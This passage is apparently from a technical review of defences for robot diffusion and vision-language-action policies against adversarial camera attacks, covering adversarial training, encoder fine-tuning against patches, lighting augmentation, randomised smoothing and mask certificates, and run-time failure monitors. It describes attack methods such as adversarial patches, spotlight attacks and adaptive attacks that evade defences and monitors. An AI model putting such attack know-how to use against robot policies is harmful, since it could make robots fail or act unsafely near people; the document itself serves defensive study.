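An ordinary training step makes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute how to change the parameters. Each step of the inner search adds another forward and backward pass. The table counts the passes in each direction for one batch.

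| Training | Encoder | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| One-step search on the noise loss | 2 | 2 |
| Ten-step search on the noise loss | 11 | 11 |
| Ten-step search on the final actions, 10 denoising steps | 11 | 101 |
| Ten-step search on the final actions, 100 denoising steps | 11 | 1,001 |

A ten-step search on the noise loss thus needs 11 times as many passes as an ordinary training step. The time grows somewhat less, because the search needs gradients only for the image, not the parameters. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time and a full backward pass takes 2, an ordinary step takes 3 units and a search step takes 2. Ten search steps plus the ordinary step then take 23 units, 7.7 times as long as the ordinary step alone.

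Adversarial training would take a long time for a VLA. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) report in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that training SmolVLA, a small VLA, for simulated tasks took 114 hours on a single workstation graphics card. At 7.7 to 11 times that, adversarial training would take between five and seven and a half weeks. It would probably take longer, because they freeze SmolVLA's image encoder. This lets ordinary training skip the backward pass through the encoder, but a search for harmful images needs that pass. The diffusion policy for the Can task and its images are much smaller, so training time is unlikely to be what prevents adversarial training there.

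### Why demonstrations make it harder

A robot policy usually learns from few examples. The 200 demonstrations of the Can task show one robot and one pair of bins. The inner search produces altered copies of their images, but it adds no new positions of the can or ways to reach it.

The correct action can also change with a very small change in the image. Take again a camera image in which each pixel covers one centimetre of table. Shifting the can by a fraction $s$ of a pixel changes the pixels along its edge by about $s$ times the contrast $c$ between the can and the bin. An attacker with budget $b$ can therefore imitate a shift of

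$$s=\frac{b}{c}$$

With a contrast of 0.1 and a budget of 0.03, the shift is 0.3 pixels, or 3 millimetres. With Kalra and colleagues' budget of 0.0625, it is about 6 millimetres. Adversarial training then teaches the policy to take the same action for two images that could truly show the can in different places. This may not matter when a gripper closes on a can, but it may make a square nut miss its peg. Stronger contrast reduces the shift, to only 0.6 millimetres at a contrast of 0.5 with the smaller budget.

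A small loss of accuracy adds up over a rollout. If each decision independently has a probability $p$ of ruining the task, the success rate after $n$ decisions is $(1-p)^n$. Over 50 decisions, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 1 per cent lowers the success rate from 95 to 61 per cent. Real policies recover from some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect. But training on perturbed versions of recorded images doesn't train the policy to recover once an attack has moved the arm off course.

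### Was adversarial training ready for robots?

The best-known objection comes from Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. They built a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre, using two classifier networks. One detects hand gestures in camera images to switch the robot on and off, and the other uses laser distance readings to choose one of seven movements.

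The gesture network was trained against perturbations of zero, one or two brightness levels out of 256. Tests on the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and an operator in a surgical mask, then measured how many misread gestures wrongly switched it on or off.

| Budget in training (levels) | Accuracy on clean images (per cent) | Harmful misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4 | 2 |
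| 1 | 92.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9 | 18 |

A budget of two levels is about 0.008, roughly a quarter of what Chen and colleagues used against diffusion policies.

A stricter method, used for the laser network, guarantees that the robot will never choose to drive forwards at an obstacle that meets a set definition. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it choose to drive forwards with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Three networks with increasingly strict guarantees completed five, four and none of the scenarios.

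Lechner and colleagues also give a theorem about where errors occur. If training reduces the worst loss inside the protected situations to some value, and the network's overall training loss can't fall below that value, then the average loss outside those situations is at least as high as inside them. The laser results were consistent with this. The first two guaranteed networks failed only while driving forwards, close to the situations in which the guarantee forbids driving forwards. However, the theorem assumes that the network can't fit all its training data, so it leaves open whether a larger network could do so.

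These trials show that training a network to resist attacks can make a physical robot perform worse, but the robot made only one run per scenario with each network and was not attacked. The gesture network also had little chance to learn robust features, because the researchers retrained only its last few layers and used a one-step search.

A year later, several of the same researchers trained 456 models to see whether newer methods had removed the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*). One reason for optimism was a theoretical result on network size. A network needs about as many parameters as there are examples to memorise them, but to pass smoothly between them it needs about the number of examples multiplied by the number of values in each input. If each of the 200 demonstrations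 in the Can task has 100 recorded moments and each decision uses four images, the product is about 1.7 billion. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the requirement is probably much lower in practice, but small networks may still be part of the problem.

The 2022 experiments included no new runs on a physical robot. In a driving simulator, networks steered a car from camera images, with 400 runs for each combination of network and budget. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions, which resembled their training data. No network trained with a large budget drove safely. Adversarial training did not make the networks robust in general, since it also worsened driving in autumn scenery, which was missing from the training data.

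The gesture results are more favourable, as the accuracies (in per cent) in the next table show. AWP also disturbs the network's parameters during training. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and the ViT models are image transformers.

| Network | Budget in training (levels) | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0 | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet50 | 4 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| ViT-Small | 0 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
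| ViT-Small | 4, with AWP | 85.5 | 58.3 |
| ViT-Large | 0 | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-Large | 8, with AWP | 88.9 | 89.7 |

The clean figures come from newly collected images and the others from the original collection, which is why accuracy is sometimes higher under attack. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The driving results support a pessimistic view, but the last row of the table doesn't fit it well. Compared with the best ordinary network, the largest transformer gives up 5.2 points on clean images and gains 88.9 under attack. If a fraction $f$ of the images is under attack, it makes fewer errors overall when

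$$88.9\,f>5.2\,(1-f)$$

which holds once $f$ exceeds about 5.5 per cent. Most robots will face attacks far less often than that, but an operator may care more about one attack than about many ordinary mistakes.

### Training the encoder of a VLA

Recent work on VLAs trains only the encoder, and the clean success rate usually falls by only a few points. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced both the EDPA patch and a defence against it. The defence uses the encoder formula above with equal weights. It continues optimising the same patch from batch to batch as the encoder learns, restarting from a random pattern at intervals. This avoids most of the computation of a fresh search and exposes the encoder to patches at every stage of optimisation.

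The tests of the defence used OpenVLA, which outputs discrete action tokens, on the four LIBERO task groups. Each group had 500 rollouts, repeated with three random seeds. The table gives success rates in per cent. Without the defence, the policy never succeeded under the EDPA attack and succeeded in at most 7.5 per cent of rollouts under the UADA attack.

| Tasks | No patch, before training | No patch, after | EDPA, after | UADA, after |
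|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 34.6 |
| Object | 88.0 | 82.7 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| Goal | 73.1 | 77.2 | 26.1 | 8.4 |
| Long | 51.9 | 51.0 | 8.8 | 2.6 |

The clean success rate fell by only 1.6 points on average. The training protected the model on the easier tasks but gave very little protection on the long ones. Under patches of random noise, the trained model's success rate averaged 73 per cent, about the same as without a patch and up from 53 per cent before training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training with an unfamiliar object in the scene, whatever its pattern. Comparison with a model trained on random patches would measure how much, but the main results don't include one.

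Xu and colleagues point out that a patch sometimes covers an important object during training. The encoder then has to guess the hidden object's features, and learning to do this could harm the policy.

Their main text doesn't say whether they computed new patches against the trained model, so it is unclear how much of the protection would remain against an attacker who had a copy of the model.

### Reusing a defence on another task

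Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, answer that question for the same training method on a different model. They mainly wanted to know whether a defence learned on some tasks can protect a policy that does others. After adversarial training on task group $i$, they recorded the change in the encoder's parameters,

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{R}-\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ are the encoder's parameters before the training and $\theta_i^{R}$ those after it. Adding this change to the encoder of a policy for other tasks takes no further training. To combine changes from several groups, they averaged them and stretched the average $\bar\Delta$ back to the typical length of a single change:

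$$\Delta=\frac{r}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta,\qquad r=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|\Delta_i\|$$

The stretching matters because the changes from the Spatial and Object groups pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their average was only 7.8 units long, while the individual changes averaged 10.6 units.

The next table shows success rates (%) for OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs actions by direct regression. EDPA patches covered part of both camera images, and each rate comes from 500 rollouts. For the last column, the attacker computed new patches against the defended policy.

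| Tasks | Defence | No patch | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Goal | Transferred | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| Goal | Trained on these tasks | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Long | None | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Long | Transferred | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Long | Trained on these tasks | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

A transferred defence works almost as well as one trained on the task itself. But on the long tasks, both lose much of their protection when the attacker adapts to them. The figures for old patches, which most of the literature reports, therefore overstate the protection against a white-box attacker. Policies with either defence still reach 44 to 47 per cent, far better than the 10 per cent without one.

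Stretching the average also increased the benefit. Without stretching, success on Goal under the old patches was 76.6 per cent. Doubling the average instead gave 74.2 per cent and cut clean success from 97.2 to 86.4 per cent, so a larger change to the encoder isn't always safer.

The results for π0 are the most relevant to diffusion policies because it has a flow-matching head. On the Goal tasks, the transferred defence raised π0's success under EDPA from 49.6 to 89.8 per cent, while clean success fell by one percentage point. On the long tasks, success under attack rose from 32.8 to 71.4 per cent, but clean success fell from 81.0 to 75.8 per cent. Training that included the target tasks gave similar protection. The adaptive tests covered only OpenVLA-OFT, so the π0 figures may overstate the protection as much as the middle column of the table does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested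 the transferred defence with π0 on a real arm, where success under printed patches roughly doubled.

### Attacks outside the training

The protection can drop sharply for attacks that were not used in training. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a companion study led by two of the same researchers, describes a patch called AGSD. When OpenVLA chooses an action, the patch draws its attention away from the gripper and the target object. The study's defence, SARF, also trains only the encoder. Besides keeping the features similar, it requires the trained model to attend to the same parts of the image as the original when choosing an action, and to preserve the relations between the features of task-relevant regions.

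Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of encoder training on OpenVLA. The table gives success rates in per cent. The patches were not adapted to the defence.

| Tasks | Encoder training | EDPA patch | AGSD patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Xu and colleagues' method | 60.4 | 2.8 |
| Goal | SARF | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| Long | Xu and colleagues' method | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Long | SARF | 46.0 | 43.2 |

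Training against EDPA gave almost no protection against AGSD. SARF worked against both, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was due to its extra requirements or its training images. A transferred defence had the same gaps as the training it came from.

Success rates also depend heavily on the test. Xu and colleagues' method scored 60.4 per cent in the table under EDPA on the Goal tasks, but 26.1 per cent in their own experiments with the same policy and benchmark. Ranking defences within one study is therefore more informative than comparing success rates across studies.

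SARF needs the attention between action tokens and the image. Zhang, Yin and colleagues say applying it to a diffusion or flow-matching head would first require finding a comparable link between actions and image. In a diffusion policy with a ResNet encoder, one candidate is the effect of each image region on the denoiser's prediction at the noisy steps, where the images matter most.

### Ordinary augmentation and the loss of colour

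Many robot policies are already trained on randomly altered images, a technique called augmentation. Augmentation lowers the average loss over random changes, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss for the worst change it can find. Because augmentation doesn't search for the worst change, it adds almost nothing to the training time.

Random changes during training can cover a small set of possibilities but not a large one. A lamp with six settings of ten levels each has a million combinations, which a long training run can sample densely. A camera image has thousands of values, and random noise almost never comes close to the few patterns that mislead the encoder. In the Can task, random noise within the attack budget hardly lowers the success rate, so training on it would mostly teach the policy what it can already do.

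Watanabe and colleagues studied an attack in which the attacker places a spotlight near the robot and chooses its colour, brightness, height and beam width, without knowing how the policy works internally. In simulation, the best spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success rate to zero in all three groups of LIBERO tasks. After training with wide random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, the policy succeeded about as often under the spotlight as in normal light. On the Object tasks, for example, it scored 93.2 per cent under the spotlight and 89.8 per cent in normal light.

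The defence was less complete than it had seemed, because the augmented model had learned to ignore colour. On greyscale versions of the Object tasks, the ordinary model's score fell from 89.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the augmented model scored 90.5 per cent. Ignoring colour does not lower scores on LIBERO because its tasks rarely require telling apart objects of the same shape.

The drawback became clear on a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Watanabe and colleagues measured for SmolVLA, with 80 trials for each figure.

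| Training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| All properties varied | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| All except hue varied | 95.0 | 88.8 |

When training varied all the properties, the robot succeeded 39 times in normal light and failed 41 times. In about 37 of the failures it grasped the wrong ball, so its choice of ball was about as good as chance. Leaving hue unchanged during training removed the problem for SmolVLA. It helped π0.5 much less. That model scored 47.5 per cent in normal light without augmentation and 51.3 per cent when hue alone was left unchanged, and it failed mostly because it kept choosing the wrong colour. Both models generate actions by flow matching.

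Watanabe and colleagues call their method adversarial training and write it as a minimum over a maximum, but to save time they sample lighting at random instead of searching for the worst case, so in practice it is augmentation with wide limits. Both methods could teach a policy to ignore useful features, because training lowers the loss by whatever means is easiest, and discarding a vulnerable feature may be easier than learning to use it safely. A diffusion policy trained against faint perturbations could, for example, learn to ignore faint edges. That might go unnoticed when the robot handles a can but matter a great deal when it has to fit a nut on a peg.

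### What exists for diffusion policies

The nearest thing to adversarial training of a diffusion policy is Jiang's encoder training on the Can task. It recovered less than half of the success lost to the released patch, and far less against a better-optimised one. On the Goal tasks, encoder training recovered about 90 per cent of the success π0 had lost to EDPA. π0's much larger, pre-trained encoder may partly explain the gap, but the patches, tasks and training also differ. Lechner and colleagues' gesture results also suggest that larger networks lose less accuracy when trained against attacks.

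Other work trains diffusion policies to withstand accidental disturbances. *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) couples a diffusion policy with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop, and the two share an encoder. The paper reports strong robustness to sudden shifts of objects and to complete loss of the camera view, in simulation and on a real robot. Tests with natural disturbances like these can't replace a test under attack.

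Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained one VLA against attacks and copied the change to others. An operator could do the same with diffusion policies only if their encoders had the same design and starting parameters. Small encoders trained from scratch on different tasks don't meet this condition, because the same parameter can end up with a different role in each network. Starting every policy from the same encoder would remove that obstacle, but the encoder would still need to learn together with the denoiser to avoid the abrupt movements that Chi and colleagues saw.

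## Can averaging over random noise give a guarantee?

Averaging over random noise can give a mathematical guarantee, but for a diffusion policy the guarantee covers changes to the input much smaller than those attackers make. The method, called randomised smoothing, combines a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. A guarantee would hold against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented, whereas tests of purifiers, patch removers and adversarial training show only how well a system withstands the attacks that were tried.

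In what appears to be the only test on diffusion policies, smoothing undid almost all the damage on an easy task but none of it on Push-T. Against patch attacks, a certificate that uses masks instead of noise has given better results on VLAs, including some with flow-matching heads.

### A guarantee for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when the image contains random noise:

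$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. If $f$ chooses the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. The length is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.32.

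The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the measured probabilities. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations. The classifier that suffers most from this has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. An outcome that had probability $p$ before the attack therefore still has a probability of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

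The argument holds however $f$ works internally, even if $f$ is itself random, as a diffusion policy is. $R$ is also the largest radius that these probabilities alone can guarantee, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

### How small the guarantee is

Changing each of the 21,168 values in an 84 by 84 colour image by $u$ gives a perturbation of length about $145u$. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers a uniform change of up to 0.0034 per value, which is roughly a ninth of Chen and colleagues' budget of 0.03 and slightly less than one brightness level.

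The next table shows the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, with each radius converted into a uniform change to an 84 by 84 image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a guarantee at that radius.

| Certified radius | Change per value at 84 by 84 | Certified accuracy (per cent) | Accuracy without attack (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
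| 0.5 | 0.0034 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.0069 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 0.0137 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 0.0206 | 12 | 44 |

Even the largest radius falls short of 0.03. The guarantee is probably weaker for small images, since Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. An attack on all four images that the Can policy uses per decision also has twice the L2 norm of the same attack on one image, so a radius of 0.5 would cover a change of only 0.0017 per value.

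Adding more noise can't make the guarantee large enough. Covering a change of 0.03 to a single image takes a certified radius of about 4.4. Even when all of 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the certified radius is only about 3.8 times $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to exceed 1.1, which is more than the range from black to white.

Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Classifying a picture without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the smoothed classifier gave no answer for 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force close votes, and a robot's designer would have to decide what the arm does when there is no answer.

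### Why plans are hard to combine

Voting works for a classifier because its outputs can be counted. Two plans from a diffusion policy are almost never identical, so we can't measure the probability of any single plan by counting. Taking the mean instead of a vote brings back the weakness of plain regression. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it.

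The mean does come with a guarantee, but a weak one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, prove a lemma about smoothed outputs that stay within fixed limits. Applied to an arm coordinate $a$, it limits the shift in the mean to

$$\frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|\delta\|$$

For a coordinate with a range of 50 centimetres, noise of 0.25 and a perturbation of length 0.5, this bound is 80 centimetres, which is more than the whole range. A sharper calculation gives 34 centimetres, which is still too large to be useful for grasping a can.

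A median is less sensitive to a few extreme plans. By the probability bound above, the median under attack must lie between the $\Phi(-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ percentiles of the outputs without attack. With the same noise and perturbation, these are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. If the plans split between left and right, that interval contains both routes and the obstacle between them.

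Taking the median of each coordinate separately can also produce a position that no plan contained. Suppose three plans put the gripper at (4, 0), (−2, 4) and (−2, −4), measured in centimetres from the centre of a post with a radius of 3 centimetres. All three positions are outside the post, but the median of each coordinate gives (−2, 0), which is inside it.

Voting over groups of plans avoids both problems. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to text-generating models by first sorting each output into a class, and suggests that the classes could be discrete service-robot commands. For a diffusion policy, the classes might be "goes left" and "goes right", and the robot would carry out one of the sampled plans from the winning class. Seferis and colleagues also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice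 with little loss, which would bring the number of copies closer to what a robot could process.

However, the guarantee then covers only the class, so the arm will still go left but may not clear the obstacle. The designer also has to fix the classes beforehand, because groups formed from the sampled plans would change under attack. When both routes are equally good, a diffusion policy may choose each half the time even without an attack, which makes the certified radius zero. Starting every copy's denoising from the same random action sequence, and using the same noise at each step, should reduce this problem because only the image noise could then change the route.

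One could also smooth the features instead of the plans, by averaging the encoder's output over noisy images and denoising a single plan from the result. This never averages a left route with a right one. But bounding how far the features move doesn't bound how far the plan moves, because a small change in the features may switch the denoiser from one route to the other. A guarantee for the actions would need a separate bound on how sensitive the denoiser is to changes in the features. The denoiser would also need training on averaged features, which ordinary training doesn't include.

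### The test on diffusion policies

Patil and colleagues tested the simplest version, which averages the plans from 100 noisy copies of the images. They attacked with live perturbations and a budget of 0.0625. They chose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on Lift and 0.05 on Push-T so that the policies still worked without an attack. The table gives success rates under attack in per cent.

| Policy | Lift, no defence | Lift, smoothed | Push-T, no defence | Push-T, smoothed |
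|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 25 | 98 | 23 | 24 |
| VQ-BeT | 8 | 66 | 10 | 10 |
| IBC | 21 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Vanilla BC | 48 | 52 | 8 | 8 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patil and colleagues attribute the poor results on Push-T to its several valid routes, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Without an attack, smoothing lowered the diffusion policy's score on Push-T only from 88 to 84 per cent, so averaging the plans did little harm by itself. Vanilla BC, which gives a single answer for each image, gained almost nothing from smoothing even on Lift. The noise on Push-T was also only half as strong as on Lift, and weaker than the attack's limit per pixel. A test with equal noise on both tasks would help separate these explanations.

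The recovery on Lift did not come from a guarantee. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies could certify a radius of only about 1.5 times $\sigma$, or 0.15 on Lift, at the 99.9 per cent confidence level that Cohen and colleagues used. The attack's perturbation could reach a length of 9.1 in each image, about 60 times that radius. The policy probably recovered because the noise disrupted a finely tuned perturbation, and an attacker might get around that by averaging over the noise, as the stronger attacks on purifiers do. Patil and colleagues don't say whether their attack did so. The later version of the study, by Kalra and colleagues, lists defences as future work.

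### Guarantees for a whole rollout

Certifying each decision separately is fragile, because one uncertified decision leaves the rest of the rollout without a guarantee. It is also stricter than necessary, because some actions matter less than others. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of the video game Pong, where the player's moves matter most as the ball approaches the paddle. The paper therefore certifies the total reward and allows individual actions to change.

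Their attacker has a single budget $B$ for the whole episode,

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}\le B$$

and can save it for the moments that matter. The attacker also adapts. Noise at one step affects the robot's movement and so the next image, and the attacker can choose the next perturbation accordingly. The perturbed images then no longer form a simple shifted cloud, and the proof for classifiers breaks down. Kumar and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives, because in the worst case such an attacker can do no better than to spend the whole budget on one value of the first observation.

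If a task succeeds with probability $p$ under noise alone, it therefore succeeds under attack with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$. A policy that succeeds 97 per cent of the time under noise alone would still succeed at least 81 per cent of the time if the attack budget $B$ equals $\sigma$, and at least 45 per cent of the time if $B$ equals $2\sigma$.

This suits a diffusion policy well. The policy sees one noisy copy of the images per decision, so it doesn't have to average several plans and needs almost no extra computation. The success rate, which is what the operator cares about, is the number that has to stay high.

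The budget is again the difficulty. A Can rollout with 50 decisions uses 200 images, or about 4.2 million pixel values. If the budget equals $\sigma=0.1$, it allows a constant change of only 0.00005 per value, about an eightieth of one brightness level. A perturbation of 0.03 per value throughout the rollout has a length of 62, compared with the budget of 0.1. The same perturbation applied to a single decision, such as the grasp, still has a length of 8.7.

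Kumar and colleagues tested their method on Pong, another Atari game and two simple control problems. On at least two of the four, the guaranteed average score was higher than the score an undefended policy achieved under a practical attack. *CROP* instead limits the perturbation at each step, so its total length over $H$ steps can be $\sqrt{H}$ times as large. It certifies both single actions and total reward, but for policies that score a fixed list of actions, which a diffusion policy doesn't do. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later proposed a way to bound the average total reward directly.

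A guarantee for a smoothed policy does not apply to the same policy run without noise. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding noise of 0.1 cut the success rate to about 65 per cent when there was no attack. The researchers therefore recommend running the policy without noise, and they treat the guarantee only as a check on how smoothly the policy behaves.

### A certificate for patches

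Averaging over random noise is poorly suited to defending against patches. A patch that covers 5 per cent of an 84 by 84 image and changes each value by 0.5 moves the image an L2 distance of about 16, over 30 times a certified radius of 0.5. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses masks instead, so the strength of the patch's pattern doesn't matter.

The method lays out a grid of square masks so that any patch up to a chosen size fits entirely under at least one of them. It applies one mask $i$ and computes a plan $A_i$, then adds each second mask $j$ in turn and computes a plan $A_{i,j}$. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so the attacker cannot influence the plan computed with that mask. If none of the second masks changes the plan much, $A_i$ must be close to an unattacked plan, and the robot carries out $A_i$.

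Lu and colleagues divide the change $d$ caused by each pair of masks by a typical value $Q_{i,j}$ from rollouts without an attack. For a rollout with decisions $q$, the score is

$$S=\max_q\ \min_i\ \max_j\ \frac{d(A_{q,i,j},A_{q,i})}{Q_{i,j}}$$

A rollout is certified if $S$ stays below a threshold, which is also set using unattacked rollouts. In the main tests, Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that up to half of unattacked rollouts could fail certification. Certifying more of them would mean accepting larger differences between plans.

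The table gives their average success rates under attack on LIBERO, in per cent. "Certified" counts only successful rollouts in which every decision passed.

| Policy | Action head | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Altered object texture, defended | Altered object texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained with masks | Discrete tokens | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Direct regression | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
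| π0 | Flow matching | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten pick-and-place trials without an attack, four with a printed patch, and six with the patch and the defence. Three of those six were certified. With so few trials, the difference between four and six could easily be due to chance.

The certificate shows that the actions stayed close to those the policy would choose with the patch hidden. Lu and colleagues state that this doesn't imply success. Guaranteeing success also requires assuming that every rollout that stays this close completes the task.

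No such certificate appears to exist yet for a diffusion policy trained on a single task. An 8 by 8 grid would need masks about 27 pixels wide to cover a patch 19 pixels wide in an 84 by 84 image, so two masks could hide a fifth of the image. A policy trained on whole images might then fail to locate the can. All the plans would also have to share the same denoising noise. Each decision would take between 66 and 4,161 runs of the policy, depending on how soon a mask passes.

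### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the attacks in its threat model. Masks don't protect against a faint change to the whole image, and smoothing doesn't cover large patches or new viewpoints. Turning a camera by one degree shifts every edge in the image, so the perturbation is very large in Euclidean distance even though the scene is the same. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) instead trains a policy to limit the whole set of actions that uncertain sensor readings could cause. This limit is probabilistic and not yet a guarantee from the camera to the action.

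Even a small change in an action can be unsafe. A 2-centimetre shift is harmless in empty space but can drive the gripper into the edge of the bin. Staying close to the unattacked plan also doesn't help if that plan was already wrong.

The method in *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) certifies safety directly. It draws several plans from a diffusion policy, tests each against a mathematical safety condition, and carries out the best of those that pass. Such a test requires the positions of the arm and the obstacles. If these come from the attacked camera, a plan may pass the test and still cause a collision.

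## Can monitors and limits on motion contain an attack that succeeds?

Limits on motion can keep a misled robot from hitting people or objects, but they can't make it do the right task. On a real arm, a filter that slows or stops the robot along its planned path prevented every breach of the safety limits and barely changed a diffusion policy's success rate. Those trials did not include attacks on the cameras. Monitors, which look for abnormal behaviour, are less dependable. In simulation, two monitors raised almost no alarms while an adversarial patch made nearly every rollout fail.

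A run-time monitor scores how abnormal a rollout looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A safety filter checks each planned motion against fixed rules and changes or stops any motion that breaks one. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that both work on the robot's behaviour, so they can still stop an unsafe action after the defences of the camera images have failed.

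### Comparing one plan with the next

In the Can task, the policy plans 16 actions and executes 8, so the second half of each plan covers the same time steps as the first half of the next. Strong disagreement between these overlapping halves may mean the policy is malfunctioning, but it may also be harmless, because a diffusion policy can switch between equally good routes from one plan to the next.

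Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, avoid this problem by comparing batches of plans. At every decision the policy draws many plans, and a measure called STAC computes the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the moments they share. One such distance is

$$D=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

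Here $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the new one, $k$ measures how similar two plans are, and the bars denote averages over pairs. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, $D$ is close to zero. It grows when some movements are more common in the new batch than in the old one.

STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout. Agia and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of successful rollouts stay below it. This limits false alarms to about 5 per cent of successful rollouts in similar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

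A policy can also fail while its plans agree, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place. The full monitor, Sentinel, therefore also uses a general-purpose vision-language model to check from video of the rollout whether the robot is making progress. Each check took GPT-4o 14 seconds on average.

### Detection rates, false alarms and delay

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on diffusion policies that failed by accident, mostly because an object had an unfamiliar size or position. In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC detected 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successful rollouts. STAC detected only 44 per cent of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way. Adding the video check raised the detection rate to 93 per cent and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

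On a real mobile robot that pushes a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful rollouts. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could still be about 70 per cent.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which doesn't need a batch of plans. It uses a network trained on successful demonstrations to turn their observations into values that look like ordinary random noise. An unfamiliar observation produces an unusually large value, and the size of that value is the score. The threshold changes over the rollout because some stages of a task normally score higher than others.

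They tested this and several other scores on diffusion and flow-matching policies. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Even with the best score for each setting, accuracy was only about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. Computing their main score took at most 0.04 seconds per decision, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 plans. In their simulations, STAC also usually raised its alarm after a successful rollout would have ended.

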